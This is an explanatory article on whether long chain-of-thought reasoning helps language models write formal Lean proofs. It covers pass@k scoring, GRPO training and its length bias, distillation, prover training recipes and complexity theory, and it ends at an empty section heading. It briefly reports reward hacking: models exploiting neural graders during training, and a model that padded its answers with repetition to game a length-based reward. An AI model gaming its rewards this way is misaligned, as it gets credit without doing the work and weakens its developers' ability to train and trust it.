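# Long chain-of-thought reasoning in language models and its value for formal proof generation

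## What a long chain of thought is, and what a formal proof is

A long chain of thought is the working text that some language models write before they answer. The model uses this text, which often runs to thousands of words, to try an approach, check it, and perhaps abandon it for another. Formal proof generation is the task of writing a mathematical proof as code, in a language strict enough that a computer can check every step. Many of the models researchers have built for this task since 2025 reason at length before they write the code, which raises the question of whether the reasoning helps enough to justify the extra computation.

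Long reasoning raises the success rate of a prover (a language model trained to write formal proofs) on hard problems, but it often wastes computing on easy ones. Even a higher success rate doesn't show that reasoning was the best use of the computing, which could have gone to more tries at the problem or a round of repairs after the computer reports an error.

### Long and short chains of thought

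Language models read and write text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. The price and running time of a model grow with the number of tokens it writes, so researchers usually state both in tokens.

A short chain of thought is a brief explanation that goes straight from the question to the answer, with no backtracking. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasoning Era*, a survey of the subject, make the contrast with the long kind fairly exact. They picture a chain as a series of steps, n₁ to n_k. In a short chain, k stays below a small bound B_s, each step leads only to the one after it, and no step appears twice. A long chain drops these restrictions, and each one it drops corresponds to a trait:

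- Deep reasoning: the bound on the number of steps rises from B_s to a much larger B_l, so there is room for arguments in which many deductions hang on one another.
- Exploration: a step can lead to several possible next steps, including ones the model is unsure about.
- Reflection: a step can come up again. The model goes back to something it wrote earlier, judges whether it holds (the survey's word for this is feedback), and then repairs it or takes another route (refinement).

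Chen and colleagues require all of these. Tree of Thoughts, an earlier method in which a model branches between candidate steps, does not qualify because it lacks reflection.

This definition is somewhat idealised. Reasoning text doesn't come divided into steps, and most experiments just count tokens, so they treat a useful check the same as a pointless repetition. This may partly explain why findings about length disagree. Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which accuracy rises with reasoning length up to some threshold and then falls, a pattern researchers call overthinking. They also cite two that found no significant relation between length and accuracy.

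As Ma, He and colleagues describe in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), most reasoning models write their reasoning between an opening and a closing marker, then give the answer. Models usually learn to do this through reinforcement learning or by training on another model's reasoning. Because the boundary is clear, the reasoning is easy to switch off. Ma and colleagues put a single made-up sentence between the markers, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", and had the model continue from there.

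One model can therefore run in two modes, which papers often call CoT and non-CoT. In reasoning mode it writes the reasoning text and then the proof. In direct mode it skips the reasoning text and writes the proof, though its output can still include some explanation. In the version that Ma and colleagues used, the model could still write an ordinary step-by-step solution after the closing marker, but it had no space to explore first.

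When a prover runs in reasoning mode, the computer checks only what comes after the marker that ends the reasoning. The reasoning can be full of false claims and dead ends. These use up tokens and may mislead the model, but they can't make an invalid proof pass the check.

### Formal proofs in Lean

Mathematicians normally write proofs for other mathematicians, who can fill in the gaps, but a formal proof has to include enough detail for a machine to check it. With a proof assistant, people write definitions and theorems in something like a programming language, and the computer checks them against the rules of an axiomatic system (Avigad, Commelin and colleagues, 2024, *Anatomy of a Formal Proof*). Most research on language-model provers uses Lean, a proof assistant that is also a programming language.

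A theorem in Lean starts with its statement. Take the claim that 2 divides n(n + 1) for every natural number n:

```
theorem two_dvd_consecutive (n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by
  sorry
```

The name after `theorem` is arbitrary. The part in brackets introduces a natural number n, and the claim follows the colon, where `∣` means "divides". The keyword `by` begins a proof made of tactics.

Here `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for the missing proof. People use it to sketch an argument and fill in the parts later. It closes any goal, because it rests on an axiom that, according to Lean's reference manual, "can be used to prove anything". Lean therefore prints a warning wherever it occurs. A prover has to replace the `sorry` with a complete proof that doesn't use it.

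A tactic is a command that transforms the current goal. As a proof runs, Lean keeps track of a proof state, which is a list of the claims still to prove, each with the assumptions available for it. A tactic can close a goal, turn it into one or more subgoals, or fail. When no goals remain, the proof is complete. Three tactics matter for the example below:

- `have` proves an intermediate claim and adds it to the assumptions, much as a mathematician proves a lemma on the way to a theorem.
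- `exact` closes a goal by supplying a fact that matches it.
- `induction` splits a claim about all natural numbers into a case for zero and a case that goes from k to k + 1.

Tactics build a proof term, a full record of the argument in Lean's logic. In that logic a statement is a type, in roughly the programmer's sense, and a proof is an object of that type. The kernel, a small core program, then checks the term. According to Lean's manual, the kernel does nothing else, so a bug in a tactic can at worst produce a confusing error message, but can't make Lean accept an invalid proof. This is a large part of Lean's appeal for work with language models, since a reader who trusts the kernel and agrees with the statement doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the proof.

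Most proofs build on earlier results. In Lean, many of these are in Mathlib, a large shared library that held 107,386 definitions and 220,675 proved theorems according to the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics*. A prover that recalls the right theorem can often finish a proof in a line or two, but it gets an error if it has the theorem's name slightly wrong. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) calls library search central to any nontrivial automated proof in its overview of Lean.

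### One theorem, with and without reasoning

Here is a direct proof of the theorem above, of the kind a prover might write with no reasoning first:

```
theorem two_dvd_consecutive (n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by
  have h : Even (n * (n + 1)) := Nat.even_mul_succ_self n
  exact h.two_dvd
```

The `have` line proves that n(n + 1) is even by using a Mathlib theorem, `Nat.even_mul_succ_self`, which appears with its own short proof in LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Algebra.Group.Nat.Even*. The goal is that 2 divides n(n + 1), which Lean treats as a different statement, so the last line derives it with a second Mathlib theorem, `Even.two_dvd`.

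In reasoning mode, the model might write something like the following before the same two lines. This invented example is much shorter and tidier than a real trace.

> The claim is for all n, so I'll try induction. The base case is 2 ∣ 0 * (0 + 1), and simp should do it. For the step, we have 2 ∣ k * (k + 1) and need 2 ∣ (k + 1) * (k + 1 + 1). Maybe omega closes this. Wait, omega is for linear arithmetic and this has k times k in it, so it will probably fail. I could expand (k + 1)(k + 2) = k(k + 1) + 2(k + 1), and 2 divides both parts, but that needs a rewrite and the form has to match exactly. Is there something simpler? One of n and n + 1 is always even, so Mathlib must have this. Nat.even_mul_succ_self is the lemma that n * (n + 1) is even. The goal uses 2 ∣, not Even, but Even.two_dvd converts Even to 2 ∣. So I can use have with the first lemma, then exact with the second.

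The trace clearly shows two of the traits. The model explores three routes (induction with `omega`, induction with an expanded product, a library theorem), and it reflects when it retracts the idea of using `omega`. The reasoning has little depth because the problem is too small to need it. The trace is several times as long as the proof, and the result is the same proof as the direct guess. This often happens on easy problems. On a harder problem, the direct guess would more likely be wrong, and trying an induction that fails might be the only way for the model to find a plan that works.

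A still shorter proof is `exact Nat.two_dvd_mul_add_one n`, which uses a theorem that states exactly this claim. Mathlib's documentation lists the theorem in *Mathlib.Algebra.Ring.Parity*, but LeanSearch's copy of that file lacks it, so whether the proof compiles probably depends on which version of Mathlib is installed. A model can't work this out by thinking about mathematics, however long it thinks, but running the compiler would immediately show whether the proof works.

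### Writing a whole proof, or searching for one

Language models can generate proofs in two basic ways. The older way is to build the proof one tactic at a time. A search program gives the model the current proof state, the model proposes some tactics, and Lean runs them. Each tactic that succeeds leads to a new proof state, and the program decides which of these to extend next, so the search grows a tree. In the example, a model might propose `induction n` and then `omega` on the second goal. Lean would reject `omega` immediately, and the program would try a different branch.

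The other way is to write the whole proof at once. The model is given the statement and writes everything after `by`, and then Lean checks the result. The model isn't shown the intermediate goals, so it has to predict them. A long chain of thought has an obvious use here, since it lets the model explore in text what the search program would have explored by running Lean. However, the text is only a prediction. The invented trace was right about `omega`, but a real model can be wrong about what a tactic does and then write fifty more lines that depend on the mistake.

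According to *Compile to Compress* (2026), early work in the field concentrated on tree search and on generating single proof steps. Later groups trained models on large collections of synthetic Lean proofs. After reinforcement learning had worked well for reasoning in ordinary language, they applied it to Lean, with the compiler as the source of reward.

Many current systems fall between the two. They run the model as an agent, meaning in a loop with tools, usually the Lean compiler and a library search. The model writes a proof, reads the errors and tries again. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) has one prompt that asks the model to think step by step and then write a proof, and another that also lets it call the compiler as it works. The prompt in *Goedel-Architect* (2026) tells the model to commit to a concrete plan early and run it against the compiler, because "iterating on compiler feedback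 is how proofs get done, not silent reasoning". The system's builders presumably had reasons for this instruction, but on its own it isn't a measurement of which approach works better.

### How researchers keep score

An attempt is a model's complete output for one problem. Models pick their words partly at random, so a second attempt at the same problem can succeed where the first failed. The usual score is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

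Running exactly k attempts would give a noisy figure. Researchers instead generate a larger number n for each problem, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, all turn out to be wrong ones. Averaging over the problems gives the benchmark score. Suppose a prover makes 32 attempts at a problem and 2 are correct. Its pass@1 on that problem is 2/32, or about 6%. Its pass@8 is 1 − C(30, 8)/C(32, 8), about 44%, and its pass@32 is 100%.

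In ordinary mathematics a high pass@k can be of little use, because somebody still has to find the correct answer among the k attempts. In formal proof, Lean identifies the correct attempt automatically. This is one reason why, as Ma and colleagues note, pass@32 is the standard measure for theorem proving, while work on ordinary mathematics and coding mostly reports pass@1.

Three benchmarks come up again and again:

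- miniF2F consists of school, undergraduate and competition problems, up to the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its test set has 244 problems.
- ProofNet takes its statements from undergraduate textbooks in subjects such as analysis and algebra. It leans more on knowledge of Mathlib and less on competition tricks.
- PutnamBench has more than 600 problems from past years of the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard contest for undergraduates in North America.

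Each is a collection of formal statements for which a prover has to supply the proofs, and some of the statements contain errors.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Does long reasoning help?" can mean at least three things, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

One way to measure whether reasoning helps is per attempt. Researchers give the same prover an equal number of attempts in reasoning mode and in direct mode, then compare pass@k. This is the most common comparison and the most favorable to reasoning, because pass@k counts an attempt of 20,000 tokens the same as an attempt of 500.

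It can also mean whether reasoning helps per token. A fixed token budget can go to one long attempt (sequential spending) or to many short independent ones (parallel spending), and which works better depends on the difficulty of the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reasoning attempt takes 5,000 tokens and solves a problem 40% of the time, while a direct attempt takes 500 tokens and solves it 10% of the time. Reasoning succeeds four times as often per attempt, but 5,000 tokens also allow ten direct attempts, and the chance that at least one of them works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the problem is harder for direct mode, so that a direct attempt works only 1% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds falls to about 10%, and reasoning is much better if it still succeeds 40% of the time.

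This arithmetic applies to one problem at a time. A benchmark average of 10% might mean that the model has a one-in-ten chance of solving each problem, or that it always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest, in which case extra attempts would solve no more problems.

Ma and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a general reasoning model, on miniF2F and ProofNet. Direct mode did about as well as reasoning mode at every k from 1 to 32 and used 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens, so reasoning brought no real gain per attempt and a clear loss per token. On their other benchmarks, which covered ordinary mathematics and coding, direct mode was behind at k = 1 but caught up by the largest k, again with far fewer tokens. Whether reasoning helps per attempt can therefore depend on k. These results are only weak evidence about provers, because a general model with no special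 training in Lean may be unable to reason about it usefully.

The last version of the question, whether reasoning beats search or compiler feedback, is harder to test because the alternatives are whole systems that differ in many ways. In *MerLean-Prover*, Li, Zhu and Ren (2026) proved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition with a loop of agents that plan a proof, check the plan, write the Lean code, and revise the plan itself when it fails. They did not train the underlying models further, and they credit the design of the loop as a central factor alongside the strength of the model. Finding out how much the model's own reasoning contributed would require running the same loop with reasoning switched off, and counting failed drafts and the time Lean spends checking them for both versions.

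## How models are trained to reason at length

A model that has only learned to predict text can solve some maths problems and occasionally checks its work, but it rarely keeps this up for thousands of tokens. Two kinds of training teach models to reason for longer, and most provers go through both. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts many problems, an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In distillation, the model learns to imitate reasoning that another model wrote.

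### Learning from checked attempts

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used it to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a general model that got its long reasoning from reinforcement learning alone. One round of training has four steps:

1. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per round.
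2. An automatic check gives each attempt a reward, normally 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. For a maths question, a program compares the final answer with the known one. For a formal proof, Lean checks the code.
3. The training program computes each attempt's advantage, which measures how well it did compared with the rest of its group.
4. The program adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and attempts with a negative one become less probable.

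The advantage of attempt i, with reward r_i, is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Suppose a prover makes eight attempts at a theorem and Lean accepts two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct proof gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failed one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Other results for the group give quite different numbers:

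| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | no signal | no signal |

If only one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, training strongly reinforces that attempt. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so it is very important that training problems be neither too easy nor too hard.

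For the update, the program maximises the following quantity, averaged over the group:

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − βD

Here ρ_i is the probability of attempt i under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Raising ρ_i for good attempts and lowering it for bad ones increases the total. The clip removes the incentive to move ρ_i much outside the range 1 ± ε in one go. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized.

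This procedure does not assess the content of the reasoning. Every token in a successful attempt gets the same advantage, including those in a dead end that the model later abandoned. R1-Zero also got a reward for putting its reasoning between the right markers, weighted equally with the accuracy reward. But Guo and colleagues avoided using a second neural network to grade the reasoning, because models in large-scale training tend to find ways to exploit such graders.

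They also left proofs out of the training data, because it is hard to tell whether a proof in ordinary language is correct. Lean can check formal proofs automatically, which makes them an unusually good fit for the method.

### Why the outputs get longer

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a US high-school competition with whole-number answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over training. Its outputs grew longer throughout, although training did not reward length. Guo and colleagues also counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many by the end. They interpret this as the model learning to think for longer because doing so improves its answers.

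Some of the growth, however, came from a change the developers made. At step 8,200, they raised the cap on each attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point. Use of the word "wait" rose most sharply after step 8,000, around the time of this change.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute some of the growth in length to the way the loss is calculated. In the version of GRPO they analyse, the loss averages over the tokens of each attempt, so it divides an attempt's advantage by its length. Two of the failed proofs from the example above each have an advantage of −0.58. If one has 1,000 tokens and the other 10,000, the penalty per token is 0.00058 for the short one and 0.000058 for the long one. The model can therefore reduce the per-token penalty for a wrong answer by making the answer longer. Among correct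 answers, short ones get a stronger push per token.

Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO, drops the division by length and by the standard deviation. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained with each version, its outputs lengthened as the reward rose. Under ordinary GRPO they kept lengthening after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter. Some of the growth therefore remains after the correction, and the bias mainly affects the later part of training, when longer outputs bring little extra reward.

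Other papers disagree about how much the bias matters. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports Liu and colleagues. It used a different training method and found that a model trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct responses. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) accepts the mechanism but argues that the effects of correct and incorrect attempts roughly cancel out within a GRPO step, so the overall effect is fairly small there. It finds a larger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that treats each attempt as a single unit.

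It is also unclear whether the criticism applies to R1-Zero, the best-known case, because the formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* has no division by length. Liu and colleagues took the formula they criticize from the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO. They found the same division by length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, so the bias is a real concern for the many groups who trained models with public code.

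Comparing token use on easy and hard problems doesn't settle the matter. The finished DeepSeek-R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens on simple competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. This pattern could reflect sensible allocation, but the length bias would also produce it, because most attempts at hard problems fail and the bias lengthens failed attempts.

Separately, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. With one success in eight attempts, the absolute values of the advantages sum to 5.3, compared with 8 for an even split. Without the division, the sums are 1.75 and 4, so the lopsided problem's weight falls from 66% of the even one's to 44%. In a toy simulation with groups of eight, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reports that such extreme problems receive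 17.0% of the training signal with the division and 14.3% without it. The difference is small, and some extra weight on rarely solved theorems may even be useful when training a prover.

### New ability, or easier sampling?

If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts before training and three times in ten afterward, the training may have given it a new ability or only made it more reliable at something it could already do.

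Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reinforcement learning makes models more reliable at solving problems they could already solve. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but as k rose to the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. On this account, training makes the model favour approaches that usually work and lose some rarer ones that would have solved other problems.

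A model with 128 tries at a numerical answer will sometimes guess it, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had solved 25 such problems and had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. On programming tasks, where guessing is close to impossible, the base model also overtook the model trained with reinforcement learning when both had many tries.

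Guo and colleagues take the opposite view, that reinforcement learning can develop new strategies such as self-checking. R1-Zero's gains are large, and most of the maths models Yue and colleagues used had much more modest training on public question sets. However, Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero started from, already wrote things like "wait" and went back to check its work.

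They also found that part of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning can come from the prompt. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five benchmarks when given only the question, but 0.0% with the R1-Zero template, which tells the model to reason between markers. Reinforcement learning that starts from 0.0% can therefore show a large improvement while mostly recovering performance lost because of the template.

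For the models that Yue and colleagues tested, the evidence favours the view that training makes correct solutions easier to sample. The evidence is weaker for training runs as long as R1-Zero's, and the study did not test formal proof. A prover whose success rate rises from 0.1% to 30% per attempt needs far fewer attempts, whether or not it has gained new abilities. But Lean can pick one valid proof out of thousands of attempts, so a prover that makes that many would do worse if training had narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

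Reinforcement learning cannot improve a model that never produces a correct attempt, because every reward is zero. General models often fail to write complete Lean proofs, so developers usually give them some examples first.

### Distillation

Distillation supplies such examples. A stronger model, the teacher, writes reasoning and answers for a large set of problems. A filter removes the examples with wrong answers, and the student learns to predict the rest token by token. Guo and colleagues built a set of about 800,000 examples this way, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning examples, and trained six smaller models on it. The maths examples averaged about 6,100 tokens, so the students learned to reason at similar length as well as to use the teacher's methods.

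For small models, distillation works better than reinforcement learning alone. Qwen2.5-32B reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 through reinforcement learning and 72.6% through distillation. Yue and colleagues found that distilled models, unlike those trained by reinforcement learning, solved problems that their base models could not. This makes sense, since the distilled model is trained on reasoning that it would never have produced itself.

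The kind of reasoning a model is trained on also affects its performance. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on long chains of thought from one teacher model and another copy on short chains from a different teacher. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the first copy scored above 70% and the second stayed below 55%. Reinforcement learning then added more than 3 points to the first copy's score and almost nothing to the second's.

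The researchers also made long chains artificially, by prompting models for separate pieces (a solution step, a reflection, an answer) and joining them. Student models trained on these chains scored 48.2% on MATH-500, compared with 54.1% for those trained on chains that a reasoning model had written naturally. After reinforcement learning, the scores rose to 52.4% and 59.4%, which widened the gap.

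### Keeping length under control

When models are rewarded only for correct answers, their reasoning can grow too long. Yeo and colleagues trained two models this way after both had already learned long reasoning. Both wrote more and more until their attempts no longer fit in the window of about 16,000 tokens. Attempts that hit the limit had no answer to check, and accuracy fell, at times to almost zero. The training software they used, OpenRLHF, is one of the five implementations in which Liu and colleagues found the length bias, so the bias may have contributed.

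One way to stabilize training is to make the reward depend on the length of the model's reasoning. The reward for a correct answer is highest for a very short attempt and falls along a cosine curve to a lower value at the maximum length. The penalty for a wrong answer is harshest for a short attempt and eases as the attempt grows, which encourages the model to keep working on problems it can't yet solve. An attempt that reaches the limit gets a separate penalty. In experiments, this reward kept both length and accuracy much steadier, but length exploded when longer correct answers earned more than shorter ones.

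After enough training, the model learned to exploit the scheme by repeating itself to fill space on hard questions. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, a rough sign that it was trying fewer new approaches. Yeo and colleagues reduced the problem by penalizing repeated strings of words.

Length rewards also cause a problem in GRPO when every proof in a group fails, as *EFRame* (2025) points out. Suppose eight proofs fail, and one gets a bonus of 0.01 for being short while the others get 0. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the bonus's small scale, so the short failure receives an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone correct proof would get.

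Careful length penalties can still shorten reasoning considerably without hurting accuracy. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 9,988 output tokens before further training and 4,367 after reinforcement learning with an adaptive length penalty. Its average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 42.3% to 46.5%. More than half of the original text was evidently unnecessary, at least for a small model on these tasks.

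Budget forcing controls the length of reasoning while the model is running and needs no training. A program counts the reasoning tokens and, at a set limit, inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, so the model must answer from what it has worked out so far. To extend the reasoning, the program blocks the end marker and adds a word such as "Wait", after which the model usually continues. The made-up sentence that Ma and colleagues used for direct mode amounts to a budget of almost zero. For a prover, the upper limit can leave enough tokens to write the proof, since an attempt that runs out of tokens while still reasoning contains no proof.

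### The recipe for DeepSeek-Prover-V2

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a 671-billion-parameter prover that can run in reasoning or direct mode. They started with direct mode because short proofs are much quicker to generate and check. They used expert iteration, in which the current prover attempts the problems still unsolved, Lean checks the results, and the valid proofs are added to the training data for the next version.

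Some problems resisted this. For those, Ren and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a general model, to think through the mathematics in ordinary language and then write a sketch in Lean, with `sorry` in place of the details. A sketch for a small theorem might look like this:

```
theorem six_dvd (n : ℕ) : 6 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
  have h2 : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
    sorry
  have h3 : 3 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
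    sorry
  sorry
```

A much smaller prover, with 7 billion parameters, then tried to fill each gap as a separate problem. When it worked on `h3`, it could use `h2` as an assumption. The gaps also served as extra training problems, since they are easier than the theorems they come from and a model is more likely to solve them.

The developers then selected problems that the 7B prover couldn't solve as a whole but for which it had filled every gap. For each problem, they combined the partial proofs into a complete proof and attached it to DeepSeek-V3's original reasoning. This gave them only a few hundred examples of reasoning followed by a checked proof. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on these examples and the much larger set of direct proofs.

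DeepSeek-V3 is not a long-reasoning model, so the examples presumably taught the prover to plan and divide a proof more than to explore and backtrack. Longer exploration would have had to come from the next stage, reinforcement learning with GRPO. Each round used 256 problems with 32 attempts at each, for a total of 8,192 attempts of up to 32,768 tokens. The reward was 1 if Lean accepted the proof and 0 otherwise, plus, early in training, a bonus for proofs that kept the planned lemmas. The developers chose problems that were hard but solvable for the fine-tuned model, which avoids groups where every attempt fails.

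Finally, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 distilled its larger model into a 7B prover. It extended the smaller model's context window from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, trained it on attempts from the larger model's reinforcement learning and on proofs written without intermediate reasoning, and applied the same reinforcement learning to it. The larger model solved 82.4% of miniF2F's test problems at pass@32 in reasoning mode.

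### The recipe for Kimina-Prover

For *Kimina-Prover Preview* (2025), the Numina and Kimi teams began instead with finished proofs. They collected olympiad-style problems that already had solutions in both ordinary language and Lean, then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general model, to write the reasoning that might have led from one to the other. This produced about 20,000 examples, far more than Ren and colleagues had, but Claude had the finished proof when it wrote each one, so any false starts were invented.

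These texts had a narrow range of reflection, so the teams mixed in reasoning that an earlier model, Kimi k1.5, had produced about ordinary mathematics. Versions trained on the mixture did significantly better in reinforcement learning than versions trained on the formal examples alone. This fits Yeo and colleagues' findings on artificial chains.

Kimina-Prover's reasoning is also unusual in that the model writes pieces of Lean code between its sentences, drafting much of the proof as it reasons. During reinforcement learning, a filter required every attempt to include at least one such piece, and the pieces together had to cover at least 60% of the Lean code in the final proof. This rule guards against reasoning that has little to do with the proof, but it also means that part of the extra length comes from writing much of the proof twice.

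Training started from Qwen2.5-72B, and each round used 1,000 problems with eight attempts at each. The reward again depended only on whether the proof was completely correct. The loss came from Kimi k1.5. Like GRPO's loss, it compares an attempt's reward with an average, but it does not divide by the standard deviation, and it includes a fairly strong penalty for moving away from the previous model. Early in training, learning from failed attempts tended to make the format collapse, so the teams randomly discarded half of the attempts with negative gradients. They later distilled the model into versions with 7 and 1.5 billion parameters.

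### What changed in 2026

By 2026 developers could use existing provers to make their training data. In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained provers with 4 and 32 billion parameters. The larger one had the best reported results among open provers that don't correct their own errors. They used one existing model to translate problems from public collections into Lean and another, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, to attempt the proofs. They kept only what Lean accepted, building up roughly 800,000 examples, and trained the new provers on these from easy to hard.

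To reduce computation, Leang and colleagues limited each example in this stage to 8,192 tokens. If the reasoning and the proof didn't both fit, they dropped the reasoning and kept the proof. This mostly affected examples with the longest reasoning, so the model was trained on only a direct proof for many of them. They report that performance was comparable to training with the full text, and clearly better than cutting the text off at the limit or discarding the long examples.

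Leang and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning, using GRPO with eight attempts per problem. They kept only problems that the model solved between one and five times, and they removed the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The gains were modest, which they attributed to the quality of the earlier data, which had left little to improve. That is plausible, but modest gains would also be expected if reinforcement learning mainly makes existing ability easier to sample. Eight attempts per problem is also a much smaller search than the 32 that Ren and colleagues used.

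In the last stage, the provers trained on their own output. A separate model rewrote each known theorem in five ways, for example by simplifying or generalising it, and the prover wrote one proof for each version. Together with the proofs collected during reinforcement learning, these made about 2 million training examples. Leang and colleagues did not run the new proofs through Lean, because checking so many would have cost too much. They tested a random sample of 2,000, of which 87.8% were valid, so about one in eight of the new training proofs was wrong.

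Other systems, such as LongCat-Flash-Prover, make more use of the Lean compiler, so the model no longer has to predict everything Lean will do by reasoning alone.

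## What theory says written steps can add

The provers described so far are transformers, networks that send every token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use only what the layer below has computed, so a model with 60 layers gets 60 rounds of computation before it produces its next token, however hard the problem is. A longer prompt adds tokens to process in parallel but no extra rounds. Once the model writes a token, that token joins the input, and the next pass through the layers can build on it. Writing tokens is therefore the only way an ordinary transformer can do long computations in which each step depends on the last.

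Tracking a shuffle is an example of such work. A listener hears a list of rearrangements of five cups in a row and has to give the final order. Most people would write down the order after each rearrangement. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for small transformers trained on a version of this task with 60 possible orders. Models that wrote down the order as they went got every answer right, even with 128 rearrangements. Models that didn't could follow about the first 8 rearrangements with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight.

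### What the theorems prove

Theorists study this limit by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from input to output. Five classes of problems matter here, and each contains the one before it:

- AC⁰: problems for circuits of constant depth and polynomial size (the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n). The gates are AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs.
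- TC⁰: the same, plus majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. These let a shallow circuit count.
- NC¹: problems for circuits of polynomial size whose depth can grow with log n, with at most two inputs per gate.
- L: problems that a program can solve with working memory proportional to log n.
- P: problems that a program can solve in polynomial time.

Theorists widely believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, but no one has proved it. Most of the claims below about what a transformer can't do depend on this conjecture or a similar one.

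Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power depends on the number of steps it writes:

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems in L |
| About n | Every task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one reading, such as the cups |
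| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

For an input of 1,000 tokens, log n is about 10, and Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem that so few steps would help solve. The limits hold for fairly realistic transformers whose numerical precision grows slowly with input length. The positive results need idealised attention, which spreads its weight equally over the tokens it selects, and slightly generalised normalisation.

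*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers whose numerical precision is fixed at a constant number of bits, which is closer to how real hardware works. Without written steps, such a transformer can compute only functions in AC⁰, a class too weak even to tell whether a long string contains an odd number of ones. With T steps, it can simulate any circuit of T gates. Each token records the output of one gate, and later passes look up the values they need. The construction may use different weights for each input length.

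Li and colleagues also trained small models on four tasks. On one, which is much like the cups, models that didn't write steps mostly guessed. Written steps in the training data give a model more to learn from, so to control for this, they trained another version with the same intermediate results as labels but made it answer without writing them. On all three tasks that are hard to do in parallel, it did worse than the version that wrote its steps.

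The results closest to mathematics come from *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which studies arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations over whole numbers modulo a prime. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can give the answers directly at every problem size. But a transformer with five layers and constant width can write out the solution in ordinary notation. In the experiments, three-layer models that wrote steps were almost perfect, even on equations in five variables that needed about 500 tokens of working. Models that answered directly mostly scored below 60%, even with more layers.

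None of the chains in these constructions backtracks. Apart from their length, they are short chains of thought in Chen and colleagues' sense. The theorems explain why writing out intermediate steps helps, but they don't show any benefit from exploration or reflection.

### One long chain against many short ones

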